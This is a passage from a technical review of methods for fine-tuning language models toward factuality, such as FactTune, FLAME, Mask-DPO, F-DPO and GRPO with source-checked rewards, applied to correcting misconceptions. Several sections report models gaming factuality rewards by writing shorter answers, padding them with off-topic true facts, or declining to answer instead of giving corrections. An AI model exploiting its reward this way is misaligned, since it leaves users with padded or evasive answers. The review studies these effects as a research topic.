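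| Qwen 2.5-1.5B | Held-out facts before | Highest, any epoch | After five epochs | Responses preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.1 | 86.9 | 79.5 | 50.5 |
| Self-distillation | 82.1 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 52.3 |
| Attention only | 81.7 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 47.2 |

Both remedies avoided the late drop, but the evidence is weaker than in the main experiment. The test had only 229 facts, so the final gap between ordinary fine-tuning and self-distillation is about 13 questions. Ordinary fine-tuning ended only about 6 questions below the starting model. It also had the highest accuracy of all after three epochs, so stopping then would have protected these facts as well as either remedy. The quality scores come from 200 instructions and vary by a point or two between runs, so self-distillation's small advantage there is uncertain.

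### What this implies for corrections

None of these studies trained a model on corrections to popular myths, so applying their results to corrections is an inference. The most useful step is probably to check whether the model can already give the correction. Before writing any training data, a developer could ask the knuckle question many times with different prompts, as Gekhman and colleagues did with their own questions.

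If the model sometimes answers that knuckle cracking is harmless, the correction is maybe-known or weakly known. Training then only has to make an answer the model already gives sometimes more likely, which would explain how 40 truthful answers could have a large effect in the experiment by Joshi and colleagues. Fine-tuning worked best for Gekhman and colleagues on maybe-known facts. Weakly known corrections need more care, because long training on such facts did noticeable damage.

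If the model never gives the correct answer, the correction counts as unknown, whether the model has no idea or has learned a misconception. Gekhman and colleagues deliberately avoided invented facts about real people, such as Barack Obama being born in London, because they wanted to study adding knowledge rather than replacing it. Correcting a firmly learned myth is also a replacement, so their results don't show how much harm the correction would do.

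The difference between ignorance and a learned myth could matter for self-distillation, because the teacher has learned the myth too. For a one-token answer with $\lambda$ and $\tau$ both equal to 1, the loss is smallest when the model's probabilities are the average of the teacher's and those of a model that is certain of the target. If the teacher doesn't know the answer, and gives 1% to the correct town and 1% to each of 99 others, this average gives the correct town 50.5% and every other town 0.5%, so the correct town is by far the most likely answer. If the teacher gives 1% to the truth and 99% to the arthritis myth, the average is 50.5% for the truth and 49.5% for the myth. With the temperature of 0.5 that Kaplan and colleagues used, the split would be about 63% to 37%.

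Self-distillation might therefore protect misconceptions along with true facts. Applying the penalty only to training examples that aren't corrections could avoid this, but none of these studies tried it. Attention-only training could perhaps make the model more likely to give a correction it already knows, but it would probably fail to teach the model a new one.

The fact-checkers' corrections used for model immunization probably include some facts the model has already learned and some that are new to it. A model may have learned that vaccines don't cause autism, for example, but not the exact figure that a senator misquoted. Preference training on a model's own samples mostly avoids introducing new facts, but it can't supply a correction that never appears in those samples.

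The results on interference also suggest that training a model to deny that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis could harm its answers to similar questions, such as whether rheumatoid arthritis can damage the knuckles, much more than its answers about the capital of France. Researchers could test for this directly by sorting real myths by how often the model already gives the correct answer, training on the corrections in each group separately, and then testing the model on true claims that closely resemble the myths.

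## Ranking answers by Wikipedia or by the model's own confidence

Since training on new facts can damage old ones, the safest source of training text may be the model itself. If a model writes the same biography ten times, some versions will contain fewer errors than others. Preference training can favour those versions without introducing facts the model couldn't already produce. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) did this without human labels. It compared ranking the versions by checking them against Wikipedia with ranking them by how consistently a model answers questions about the same facts.

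### From sampled answers to preference pairs

The researchers sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. For each of 150 medical conditions, they sampled six answers to each of six questions, such as what the common symptoms of a stroke are. They then paired every answer with every other answer to the same prompt. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so the biographies gave 296 × 45 = 13,320 pairs. Six answers make 15 pairs, so the 900 medical questions gave 13,500. The final numbers were somewhat lower because they dropped ties.

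GPT-3.5 first split each answer into atomic claims, which are single checkable statements such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris". One version of the method, FactTune-FS, uses a reference-based reward, meaning a score based on an outside source, in this case Wikipedia. A Llama-1-7B model fine-tuned for fact-checking compared each claim with the Wikipedia article. The answer's score is its FActScore, which *FActScore* (2023) defines as the share of an answer's atomic claims that a chosen source supports.

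The other version, FactTune-MC, uses the model's own confidence as the reward. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and Llama-1-7B answered it 20 times. The researchers grouped matching answers and scored each claim by the share of answers in the largest group. This method relies on calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

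The two scores for an answer $y$ are

$$s_{\text{FS}}(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[\text{Wikipedia supports } a]\qquad s_{\text{MC}}(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\frac{\max_k n_k(q_a)}{20}$$

Here $A_y$ is the set of atomic claims in the answer, and $|A_y|$ is the number of claims. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The question made from claim $a$ is $q_a$, and $n_k(q_a)$ is the number of sampled answers to $q_a$ in the $k$-th group of matching answers.

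In each pair, the answer with the higher score became the preferred one. The researchers first used SFT on all the sampled answers, then DPO on the pairs. Automatic scoring was much cheaper than fact-checking by hand. They cite an earlier project that spent about $2,000 to check 505 biographies by hand, and at that rate, checking their 2,960 training biographies would have cost nearly $12,000.

### Fewer errors, but not always more facts

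The researchers tested the models on 59 other people and 50 other medical conditions. The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer according to FActScore, and the percentage of correct claims.

| Model and training | Biographies, correct | Biographies, incorrect | Biographies, accuracy | Medical, correct | Medical, incorrect | Medical, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
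| Llama-1, SFT only | 13.78 | 12.16 | 56.8 | 10.75 | 6.31 | 63.0 |
| Llama-1, FactTune-FS | 14.81 | 3.75 | 81.2 | 10.88 | 4.50 | 70.7 |
| Llama-1, FactTune-MC | 10.59 | 2.94 | 78.3 | 12.31 | 6.88 | 64.2 |
| Llama-2, SFT only | 12.19 | 5.19 | 70.1 | 11.75 | 6.75 | 63.5 |
| Llama-2, FactTune-FS | 17.06 | 2.00 | 89.5 | 12.53 | 3.47 | 78.3 |
| Llama-2, FactTune-MC | 11.31 | 2.06 | 84.6 | 11.41 | 4.80 | 70.4 |

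Training on either ranking greatly reduced errors in biographies. With the Wikipedia ranking, Llama-2 also stated 40% more correct facts than after SFT. With the confidence ranking, Llama-2 stated slightly fewer correct facts than after SFT, and Llama-1 stated about a quarter fewer. FActScore doesn't measure this loss because it counts only the share of stated facts that are correct.

The medical results are weaker. FactTune-MC raised errors per answer from 6.31 to 6.88 in Llama-1 and from 5.50 to 5.69 in Llama-2-Chat, Meta's chat version of Llama-2. Nearly all the averages in the table are consistent with a test on just 32 answers, so these small increases may be due to chance. But they hardly support Tian and colleagues' conclusion that training with either score reliably reduces the number of incorrect facts.

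A model trained on an automatic score may learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. To test for this, the researchers hired people to check answers from Llama-1 against the relevant Wikipedia articles. They found that FactTune-FS raised accuracy from 58.2% to 84.6% on biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% on medical questions. The automatic score, FActScore, showed a similar gain for biographies but a larger one for medical questions, 27 points instead of 18. The improvement is therefore real, though FActScore probably exaggerated it for medicine. The human evaluation didn't include FactTune-MC.

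In one published sample, the model wrote after SFT that the Indian businessman Mukesh Ambani was born in Mumbai, a natural guess. After training with either score, it correctly wrote that he was born in Aden, Yemen. The researchers chose this example, so it is weak evidence of how often such corrections happen.

### Why agreement can't tell a myth from its correction

The Wikipedia score of a claim depends on what the claim states, but the confidence score, as Tian and colleagues describe it, depends only on the question made from the claim. If 19 of 20 samples answer that Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello, the claim that he plays the cello scores 0.95, and so does the claim that he plays the flute.

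Suppose the model is asked what cracking your knuckles does to your joints, and 17 of 20 samples repeat the misconception that it causes arthritis. The claim that it causes arthritis scores 0.85, and so does the claim that it is harmless, because both lead to the same question. If two answers differ only in this claim, they tie and the researchers discard the pair.

One could fix the score by counting only the samples that agree with the claim. This would help when the model's usual answer is right. The flute claim, for example, would get a very low score, as it should. But the fix would do harm when the usual answer is wrong. The arthritis claim would still score 0.85, and the correction at most 0.15, so DPO would train the model towards the myth.

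Even without the repair, the score can favour a myth indirectly. Suppose the other four claims in an answer average 0.6. Adding a claim about knuckles raises the average to 0.65, so an answer that mentions the subject scores higher than one that doesn't. Most answers that mention it will repeat the myth, so training may lead the model to state the myth more often.

The score works much better against fabrications. When the model guesses a birthplace, for example, the 20 answers disagree and the claim scores low, so training favours answers without such guesses. True facts that the model recalls inconsistently also score low, which would explain why biographies lost correct facts along with false ones.

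The question format may partly explain the weakness on medicine. The instructions for GPT-3.5 included yes-or-no questions as examples, such as whether the symptoms of breast cancer include a lump. If every sample is a yes or a no, the largest group holds at least half of them, so even a guess scores 0.5 or more, while a guess about a birthplace can score as low as 0.05.

The training questions concerned famous people and common diseases. Some medical answers may have contained popular myths, but the researchers did not test misconceptions separately. They also tested only models with 7 billion parameters. Llama-1 generated all the confidence samples, including those used to train Llama-2, so the scores used to train Llama-2 measured Llama-1's confidence.

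#### Evidence from error detection

Later work on detecting errors supports the concern about myths. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested a closely related measure, semantic entropy, on TruthfulQA. Semantic entropy is zero when all sampled answers mean the same thing, and rises as they spread over more meanings. With five samples per question, it could reach about 1.6, but it averaged only 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. A randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Probes of the model's activations scored between 77% and 92% on this comparison, although they may have relied partly on wording.

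*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) separately examined self-consistent errors, in which the model's most probable answer and 15 sampled answers all have the same wrong meaning. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), semantic entropy scored 88% on the other errors in the 2025 study but only 46% on the self-consistent ones, slightly worse than guessing. Self-consistent errors were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones.

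Newer models make such errors too. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), several people asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the same hard science questions, and on 28% of them, all got confident wrong answers. Few people hold any belief about these questions, so the errors are not popular misconceptions. Some came from the model's tendency to choose options in certain positions.

Another kind of self-confidence reward comes from asking the model whether its own answer is true. *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (2024) does this after training the model to judge its answers more accurately. This score depends on what the claim states, so it could differ between the cello and the flute. But a model that has learned the knuckle myth will probably rate it as true.

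### Where the better answer comes from

Ranking sampled answers against Wikipedia can place a correction above a myth only if one of the answers contains the correction, which is unlikely when the model has firmly learned the myth. One remedy is to let the model read the relevant source while it writes the preferred answer.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tried this with biographies and found that it backfired. They trained Llama-2-7B on 500 people and tested it on 183 others. In some versions, the same model wrote the target or preferred biographies while consulting retrieved text. The table shows FActScore and the average number of correct and incorrect claims.

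| Llama-2-7B | FActScore | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| No fine-tuning, with retrieved text | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with retrieved text | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring biographies written with retrieved text | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

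The biographies written with retrieved text were the most accurate, but training the model to prefer them to its ordinary ones lowered the original FActScore by 40%. Lin, Gao and colleagues think the preferred biographies contained facts unknown to the model, and that training on these made it more likely to make things up. Their explanation agrees with the experiments on new facts, in which learning unfamiliar answers made models less accurate.

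Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, got a similar result with Llama-3.1-8B. When the preferred answers came from the same model with a reference document in its prompt, the share of correct sentences fell from 49.2% to 39.4%. When they came from the model without a document, the share rose to 77.5%. Answers sampled from a different model, InternLM2-7B, raised it to only 59.4%.

The model trained on the documents wrote 2,224 sentences on the test questions, compared with 937 before training. The training seems to have gone wrong because the model learned to write as much as a model that is given a document, even though it had none at test time.

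Training a model to prefer a well-researched article over its usual answer therefore won't necessarily correct a misconception. The two texts differ in many ways besides the misconception, and DPO can lower its loss by learning any of those differences. A short correction worded much like the model's own answer would reduce this risk, but neither study tried one.

#### Larger models and ordinary requests

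Lin, Gao and colleagues also trained Llama-2 70B, ten times the size of the models in the original comparison, on varied instructions. Some instructions, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon, don't need factual answers, so they had the model classify which ones did. For those, they used the model's own answers as SFT targets and added preference pairs ranked by factuality. For the rest, they used human-written targets. All instructions also had preference pairs ranked by helpfulness.

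Ranking by helpfulness alone made answers longer and raised the number of errors per biography from 26.8 to 35.0. The full FLAME method reduced errors to 28.5, while correct claims rose from 24.6 to 25.9 and FActScore from 42.3 to 47.9. A GPT-4 judge chose FLAME's answers 51.2% of the time. Adding only factuality pairs to the standard SFT model gave a similar FActScore of 47.1, but the judge chose that model's answers only 40.8% of the time.

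These gains are much smaller than the 19 points that FactTune-FS added on Llama-2 biographies. The models and data differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that FactTune trained and tested on the same task. For rare people, FLAME's improvement also came partly from writing less. In one example, the helpfulness-trained model made many errors in a detailed biography of a little-known actress, while the FLAME model wrote a shorter one.

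*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes this as a general problem with factuality pairs. More accurate answers tend to be shorter because they lack false statements, so a model trained with DPO can learn to produce much shorter answers.

### One myth among many claims

Ranking whole answers is an imprecise way to correct a single myth. *OpenFActScore* (2025) notes that FActScore assumes every atomic fact matters equally. A medical answer from Llama-2 contained about 18 claims, so replacing a dangerous myth with the truth would change its score by less than 6 points. An answer that repeats the myth but gets two more minor details right would still rank above one that corrects it, and DPO would then make the myth more probable.

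Gu and colleagues designed Mask-DPO to prevent this. The quantity that DPO raises for the preferred answer is a sum over its sentences:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}$$

Here $s_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ sentences and $s_{<i}$ are the sentences before it. Ordinary DPO raises the whole sum, including the terms for false sentences. Mask-DPO leaves false sentences out of the sum for the preferred answer, and true sentences out of the corresponding sum for the rejected one. A separate model, ANAH-v2, labels each sentence as true or false.

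The training set had 8,046 questions, and the 177 test questions covered different topics. The table shows the percentage of correct sentences according to ANAH-v2 and the percentage of correct claims according to FActScore. The FactTune row shows results from Gu and colleagues' own run of the method, which used FActScore to rank the pairs.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Test questions, ANAH-v2 | Test questions, FActScore | Biographies, FActScore |
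|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.2 | 19.4 | 30.3 |
| FactTune | 56.8 | 22.7 | 38.0 |
| Sentence labels, no mask | 68.4 | 23.4 | – |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5 | 25.6 | 39.4 |

Mask-DPO raises the score given by ANAH-v2 by 28 points, but this is weaker evidence than an independent score would be, because ANAH-v2 also labelled the training data. On the same questions, the gain is 6 points by FActScore, which Mask-DPO did not use in training. Masking accounts for 9 points of the ANAH-v2 gain and 2 points of the FActScore gain.

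Masking doesn't stop a model from leaving out facts. On biographies, Mask-DPO scored slightly higher than FactTune but stated fewer correct facts, 12.2 compared with 15.9 for FactTune and 16.8 for the original model.

#### Does it carry over to other subjects?

Mask-DPO improved answers on topics absent from training, and training on more topics helped more than training on more questions per topic. With the same amount of data, training on one question for each of 2,682 topics gave a score of 69.0% on ANAH-v2, while three questions for each of 894 topics gave 65.0%. Training on the topics closest to the test topics, as measured by the model's own representations, gave 73.4%, compared with 68.9% for the most distant ones.

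Gu and colleagues suggest that training on one topic also sharpens the boundaries between nearby topics in the model's knowledge. To show that training had changed what the model knew, they sampled 256 answers to each question and kept the best. The original model's best answers scored 81.0% and the trained model's scored 94.1%. They argue that the gap would have closed if training had only made existing good answers more likely. But the score is the share of correct sentences, so a model that had learned to omit doubtful details would also score higher.

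Training on a single task carries over much less to other tasks. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on biographies ranked by FActScore, using DPO and four related methods. Biographies of other people generally improved, but performance on other tasks rose only slightly or fell by up to 8.47%.

One of those tasks used questions with false premises, such as why Einstein was awarded the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics, when he actually won the 1921 prize. Such questions resemble the way users bring up misconceptions more than biographies do, although few of the premises are popular beliefs. Llama-3's performance on these questions fell.

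To find out why, Yuan and colleagues counted how often the fine-tuned Llama-2 produced a word that the original model would not have ranked first. Such words were about three times as common in biographies as in open-ended answers on other subjects. They conclude that the training had barely changed the model's behaviour outside biographies, rather than making it worse.

To address this, they added pairs about single facts. They repeatedly asked the model whether a statement was true or false, and when it gave both correct and incorrect replies, they paired one of each. Adding 2,063 such pairs improved performance by an average of 3.45% across the tasks.

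This format suits misconceptions well, since a pair about the knuckle myth would cover only that myth. But Yuan and colleagues kept only facts that the model sometimes judged correctly, so they would have left out a firmly learned myth, which the model would always get wrong.

### When the preferred answer is the false one

Developers already have large collections of preference pairs that people or models have ranked for general quality, but these rankings can favour a misconception. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* gives the example of a rater who prefers a fluent answer naming Sydney as the capital of Australia to a plain answer naming Canberra.

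The paper's method, F-DPO, starts from about 80,000 existing pairs. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as factual or hallucinated, and if only the preferred answer is hallucinated, the method swaps the two. It also adds pairs with deliberately inserted errors and balances the mixture to get 45,000 pairs.

F-DPO then puts extra weight on pairs in which only the rejected answer is hallucinated. Ordinary DPO changes the model less in response to a pair once the gap between the two answers is clear. F-DPO subtracts a constant from the gap for the pairs with extra weight, so training keeps widening the gap until it is much larger.

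The researchers tested seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The share of answers with noticeable errors fell from 42.4% to 8.4% in Qwen3-8B, and it fell from 7.2% to 0.8% in Qwen2.5-14B. Standard DPO on pairs without the factuality corrections made five of the seven models worse than before training. The paper reports consistent improvements over the original models, but errors rose from 9.8% to 11.6% in the smallest Gemma model.

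GPT-4o-mini labelled the training answers and also judged the results. Its scores agreed well with human ratings on a sample (a correlation of 0.8), but it had no source to consult. If it has learned a myth, it will label the myth as factual in both training and testing. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini and the trained model may share such errors.

### Tests on TruthfulQA

Two of these methods have TruthfulQA results that bear on misconceptions, both from multiple-choice questions. After F-DPO, Qwen2.5-14B was better at picking the one true option, but its own written answers overlapped slightly less with the reference answers than before training. The researchers attribute the lower overlap to shorter, more cautious answers. Lin, Gao and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, but they measured only word overlap, and a different kind of training scored higher on each of their two measures.

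In *GRATH*, Chen, Song and Li (2024) report the largest gain. They asked Llama-2-Chat-7B to write a correct and an incorrect answer to each of about a thousand school science questions, and did not check the answers. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO, had it rewrite the correct answers, and trained it once more. Its accuracy at picking the one true option in TruthfulQA rose from 30.2% to 54.7%, and its scores on general tests barely changed.

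The science questions have little to do with TruthfulQA's myths, but the gain may not mean that a preference for truth carried over from one to the other. DPO on the same questions with human-supplied right and wrong answers raised accuracy by only 6.5 points, and it lowered accuracy by 4.2 points in another model, Zephyr. If the model had been learning to prefer truth, the human-supplied answers should have worked at least as well as its own.

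Wording more likely explains much of the gain. The prompts included six example questions with answers from TruthfulQA's own materials, so the model may have imitated their style in its training pairs. Chen and colleagues also found that training helped more when the correct and incorrect answers in a pair differed more. This would be expected if the model was learning how true answers sound, and surface features alone are enough to identify many of TruthfulQA's true answers. The researchers report no results for answers the model wrote itself.

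The most direct pair for removing a myth would have a verified correction as the preferred answer and the model's own false answer as the rejected one. *PretrainRL* (2026) builds its pairs this way, from known facts and falsehoods sampled from the model, but uses them during pretraining rather than fine-tuning. Because the model doesn't have to produce the right answer by chance, this method could in principle correct a myth that the model repeats in every sample, though someone must know the right answer in advance.

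## Reinforcement learning with answers checked against sources

DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, usually sampled before training begins. As the model changes, it stops making some of the errors in those answers and may start making others that no pair covers. Online reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring answers from the current model.

All four training designs below that use online rewards rely on group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, a checker gives each one a reward, and training compares each answer with its group:

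$$A_i = r(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(x,y_j)$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers to question $x$, and $r(x,y_i)$ is the reward for the $i$-th answer. Training makes an answer more probable if its advantage $A_i$ is positive and less probable if negative. Some versions also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards.

The checker has to keep up with training, which is difficult when it must search the web. VeriScore, a program that extracts the atomic claims from an answer and checks each against Google results, originally took about two minutes per answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* cut this to under five seconds by running many steps in parallel and using 32 GPUs for the checking alone.

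### The short-answer problem

The obvious reward is precision, the share of an answer's claims that the sources support, which FActScore also measures. But a model can raise its precision by writing less, since it is easier to get three facts right than thirty, or by adding true statements that have little to do with the question. In an early experiment for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a model asked about Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

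The researchers therefore combined precision with rewards for detail and relevance:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[y \text{ beats } y_{\text{ref}}]$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. The last term equals $\mu$ if a language model judges the answer better than the reference model's answer $y_{\text{ref}}$, and 0 otherwise. $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are the weights on detail and relevance.

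Suppose a model writes three answers to a question, and the judge prefers only the full one to the reference answer. The table compares plain precision with the combined reward, using $\lambda=0.01$ and $\mu=0.1$. The last column shows an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 if the checker finds no error and 0 otherwise.

| Answer | Plain precision | $F/(T+1)$ | Combined reward | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
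| Short: 3 claims, all correct | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Full: 30 claims, 28 correct | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.04 | 0 |
| Off-topic: 40 claims, all correct | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1 |

Precision alone ranks the most useful answer last. The researchers added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which also lowers the reward for very short answers. The relevance bonus then moves the full answer narrowly ahead of the off-topic one. With three errors instead of two, the full answer would rank below the off-topic one.

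The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering. They first used supervised fine-tuning on the model's own most accurate answers to about 3,000 questions, then online training on another 4,000 questions. The table shows averages over six benchmarks that require long factual answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

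| Training | Precision (%) | Correct claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by precision | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| Online, precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Online, precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Online, precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| Online, all three ($\lambda=0.01$) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
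| Online, all three ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

The main model in the paper is rewarded for precision and relevance, with the weight on detail set to zero. Rewarding precision alone didn't shorten the answers here, perhaps partly because of the 1 in the denominator, but it did make them less relevant. Adding a reward for detail made them even less relevant by encouraging the model to add general facts.

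These results also help separate the effect of fresh answers from that of a better reward. The DPO pairs were ranked by precision, so the fairest comparison is with online training that rewards only precision. In that comparison, fresh answers added about 2 points of precision and 6 points of win rate. Adding the relevance term to the reward raised win rate by another 11 points, so the choice of reward seems to matter more for overall quality than fresh answers do. No human checked these scores, because checking long answers by hand is expensive.

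### An all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, judge the answer as a whole instead of counting claims:

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the sources}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A binary retrieval-augmented reward checks answers against up to ten web pages per question, collected with Google before training. During training, a search program picks the eight most relevant passages for each answer, and Qwen3-32B compares the answer with them. The reward penalizes contradictions but not missing support, so a false claim that the passages don't address is not penalized. An answer of "I don't know" also earns the full reward.

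One would expect this reward to make the short-answer problem worse. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being correct, the expected precision is 95% at any length. But an answer with five claims has a 77% chance of containing no errors, compared with 21% for an answer with 30.

The KL penalty counteracts this. The ideal solution to the reinforcement learning objective multiplies the probability of every error-free answer by the same factor, $e^{r/\beta}$, so a detailed answer keeps its probability relative to a bland one. Under a graded reward, however, the model can always gain by moving to an answer that scores slightly higher.

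However, the ideal solution assumes that the model can identify which of its detailed answers are free of errors. If it can't, writing less is the surest way to earn the reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that with a weak penalty ($\beta=0.001$), the model's answers became short and uninformative, and that $\beta=0.003$ prevented this. They still used 0.001 for their larger model, so the right strength seems to vary between models.

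The next table gives their results for Qwen3-8B. The first two columns show the percentage of false claims in long answers and the percentage of wrong answers to short questions, where the model was allowed to say it didn't know. AlpacaEval measures the general quality of responses, and the last column averages ten tests of general ability.

| Qwen3-8B | False claims, long answers | Wrong answers, short questions | AlpacaEval | General ability |
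|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Online, general quality score | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Online, VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Online, all-or-nothing | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The all-or-nothing reward reduced errors the most and left general ability intact. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, almost entirely because the model made fewer false ones. The average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

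The comparison with VeriScore may be a little unfair. As Chen, Asai and colleagues describe it, their VeriScore reward lacks the relevance term that prevented a loss of quality in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, so those scores partly reflect when they stopped. The VeriScore model's 23% drop on AlpacaEval suggests that this rule didn't protect it.

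#### Silence instead of a correction

The results on short questions are the most relevant to misconceptions. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. But the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions, and the share it answered correctly fell from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers required an answer to every question, accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after, so the model had learned when to decline to answer but had learned hardly any new correct answers.

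The same could easily happen with a myth. Suppose the starting model says 97% of the time that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, 2% of the time "I don't know", and 1% of the time that it is harmless. If the checker catches the myth, the other two answers both get a reward of 1. With a small $\beta$, the ideal solution removes the myth and keeps the two-to-one ratio between the other answers, so the model says "I don't know" 67% of the time and gives the correction 33% of the time. Training would favour the correction only if a correct answer earned a higher reward than declining.

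### A less favourable comparison

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, compared both rewards on five models and found much smaller gains in accuracy. They used five benchmarks of long answers, which GPT-5 checked. They measured recall by comparing the number of supported claims in an answer with the number typical for that kind of question. The combined score, also called VeriScore, is high only if both precision and recall are high.

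| Model and training | Precision | Recall | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, VeriScore reward | 60.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, all-or-nothing reward | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 62.9 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, VeriScore reward | 63.0 | 80.6 | 68.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all-or-nothing reward | 62.6 | 81.0 | 68.1 |

Neither reward helped Qwen3-8B much, and both slightly lowered the combined score of the smaller Qwen3-4B. Llama's combined score rose by more than 6 points, but only because it stated more facts, as its precision didn't change. The Llama models hadn't already been trained to reason before answering, so Luo and colleagues trained them to do this first, which may explain part of the increase.

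The two studies' results differ most on biographies. Chen, Asai and colleagues reported that the all-or-nothing reward cut Qwen3-8B's rate of false claims from 76.2% to 45.8%. In the later comparison by Luo and colleagues, the precision of the same model's biographies fell slightly, from 30.7% to 29.6%. The studies used different checkers and may have used different training questions and settings. Luo and colleagues were also comparing the rewards with their own method, and researchers often tune their own method more carefully. Still, the original gains may depend on training details that other developers won't reproduce.

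Their own method also checks claims against sources, but it uses SFT. VeriScore helps label each sentence of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to leave out or soften anything that depends on an unreliable sentence, and the model trains on the labels and the new answer. This raised Qwen3-8B's precision by 10.6 points and lowered its recall by 6.4. GPT-5 had instructions not to add information, so if the reasoning contained only the myth, the rewritten answer would leave it out without supplying the truth.

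### Checking the facts before training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, check all the facts before training, so they don't need to search during it. They sample eight answers to each question from the base model, extract the claims, and have Qwen2.5-72B compare each claim with Wikipedia. For their 14-billion-parameter model, this gave an average of 38 supported claims per question. Removing duplicates and unimportant claims left a checklist of about 11 facts.

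During training, a smaller model compares each new answer with the checklist. If $n_c$ facts on the list agree with the answer, $n_x$ contradict it and $n_m$ are missing from it, two of the rewards are

$$R_{\text{recall}}=\frac{n_c}{n_c+n_x+n_m}\qquad R_{\text{precision}}=\frac{n_c}{n_c+n_x}$$

The checklist can't be used to judge claims about anything else, so the researchers also trained a truthfulness model on the supported and refuted claims. This model estimates the probability that a claim is true without looking anything up. The third reward, $R_{\text{truth}}$, is the average of these estimates over the claims in the answer. The best mixture weighted each checklist reward at one quarter and $R_{\text{truth}}$ at one half. Smaller terms controlled length, format and general quality.

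The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B on LongWiki, whose questions come from Wikipedia articles, and LongFact, whose questions require detailed answers about particular subjects. All figures are percentages.

| Reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact recall | LongFact precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 66.1 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 68.5 | – |
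| FActScore | 53.2 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 69.0 | 54.7 |
| Truthfulness only | 36.9 | 72.4 | 63.3 | 79.3 | 36.8 |
| Checklist only | 67.8 | 42.4 | 72.9 | 67.2 | 95.0 |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 68.1 | 55.2 | 77.6 | 70.4 | 94.6 |

The truthfulness reward alone nearly halved recall on LongWiki, a clear case of the short-answer problem, but slightly raised it on LongFact. Li, Wang and colleagues write that rewards based on FActScore consistently raise precision and lower recall, but when they trained the base model with such a reward, recall fell only on LongWiki. How much a precision reward shortens answers seems to depend on the questions as well as the reward formula. The checklist prevented the loss of recall on LongWiki, but it did not improve precision without the truthfulness reward.

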